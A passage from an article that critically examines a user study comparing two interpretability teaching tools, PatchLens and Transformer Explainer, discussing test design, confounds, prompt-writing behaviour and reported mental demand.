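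### Did the test miss what PatchLens teaches?

Lincroft and colleagues treat the inconclusive result as evidence about what this kind of test measures. One question, about what changes inside a model when a prompt includes a few labeled examples, supports their interpretation. Three of its four answer choices, including the correct one, mention the model's weights. Transformer Explainer uses the word "weights" but PatchLens's tutorial doesn't, so a PatchLens user could have understood the idea without recognizing the correct answer. Removing this question shrinks the difference by about a quarter, from 1.22 to 0.91.

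Unfamiliar vocabulary explains the other gaps less convincingly. Two other subjects with large gaps had one question each, about why models can take in only a limited amount of text and whether a chatbot without search looks up a correct answer or generates it. Neither question mentions weights. The gap on the second question is a particular problem for PatchLens, because watching an answer form layer by layer ought to help people see that the model generates it. Dragging a cell that contains "Paris" could even suggest that the model stores finished answers in particular places, though the study didn't ask participants why they chose their answers.

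A better argument for the researchers' view is that none of the 13 questions was about patching or the logit lens. They had deliberately limited the test to subjects that either tool could teach, so it couldn't measure whether PatchLens users had learned the difference between information a model contains and information it uses. That is a good reason not to call PatchLens a failure, but the test also provides no evidence that users learned this difference. PatchLens showed no advantage on the knowledge the study did measure, and that remains the safest reading until someone tests the rest.

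The study also can't show how much either group learned, because it had no pre-test. PatchLens users scored above chance on every subject, but 52 of the 61 participants used generative AI at least several times a week and may have already known some of the answers. Random assignment makes the comparison fair on average, but groups this small can still differ by chance. The Transformer Explainer group began with noticeably more interest in learning about AI, which might have helped them, while the PatchLens group had seen more media coverage of AI and used the technology somewhat more often. Adjusting for two of these differences left the gap almost unchanged, at 1.28 questions. Including the six people the researchers had excluded reduced it to 0.54. The Transformer Explainer group scored higher in every version of the analysis, though never by a clear margin.

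### Writing prompts and finding the work easier

The difference in prompt writing is far too large to be due to chance, but PatchLens also did more to get users to write prompts. It needs a prompt before it can show anything, and each unit of its tutorial suggests writing one. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place, and nine of its 29 users never ran another. Most of the prompts its users did run just added words to that sentence. The result shows that people will experiment when they are asked to and given a pattern to follow, but not that being able to patch states made them more curious.

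Many of the participants' prompts copied the tutorial's patterns. One unit uses "Earlier I told you my favorite color" to show that the model has only the information in the prompt, and three people did the same with pets, a mother's name or another question about color. Another participant had seen false arithmetic statements in the tutorial and wrote "Cats are made up of small mice" before starting a similar sentence about dogs. Choosing a new case for a known test is a useful step toward understanding, and the workshop students had found it hard to plan experiments without such a pattern. But all these prompts vary the input, which people can also do in an ordinary chatbot. Lincroft and colleagues don't report how many participants completed a patch or interpreted one correctly. One participant spent a lot of time dragging and concluded, "I don't think I got it to work".

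PatchLens users reported significantly less mental demand than Transformer Explainer users (p = 0.009). In written comments, 45 percent of Transformer Explainer users mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge, compared with about 10 percent of PatchLens users, who more often reported trouble operating the interface. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that PatchLens users struggled with the interface, not the subject. But PatchLens teaches almost no technical vocabulary beyond "token" and "next-token prediction", so its users had fewer terms to complain about. PatchLens users also had more trouble understanding what the display meant (38 percent, compared with 24 percent). The researchers count this as a problem with the grid, but someone who doesn't know what a row or a layer represents may also not understand part of the subject. The lower demand could mean either that PatchLens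 explained the subject better or that there was less to learn.

Lincroft and colleagues suggest teaching the architecture first and letting people intervene afterward, which would combine the two tools' strengths. A study of that sequence could test the new skill by asking learners to predict, for example, what will happen if they drag the state at "The" from the Eiffel Tower prompt to the Colosseum prompt. A token's state can depend only on that token and earlier ones, and both prompts begin with "The", so the two states are identical and the answer will stay "Rome". A learner who had memorized that dragging a cell changes the city would get this wrong.
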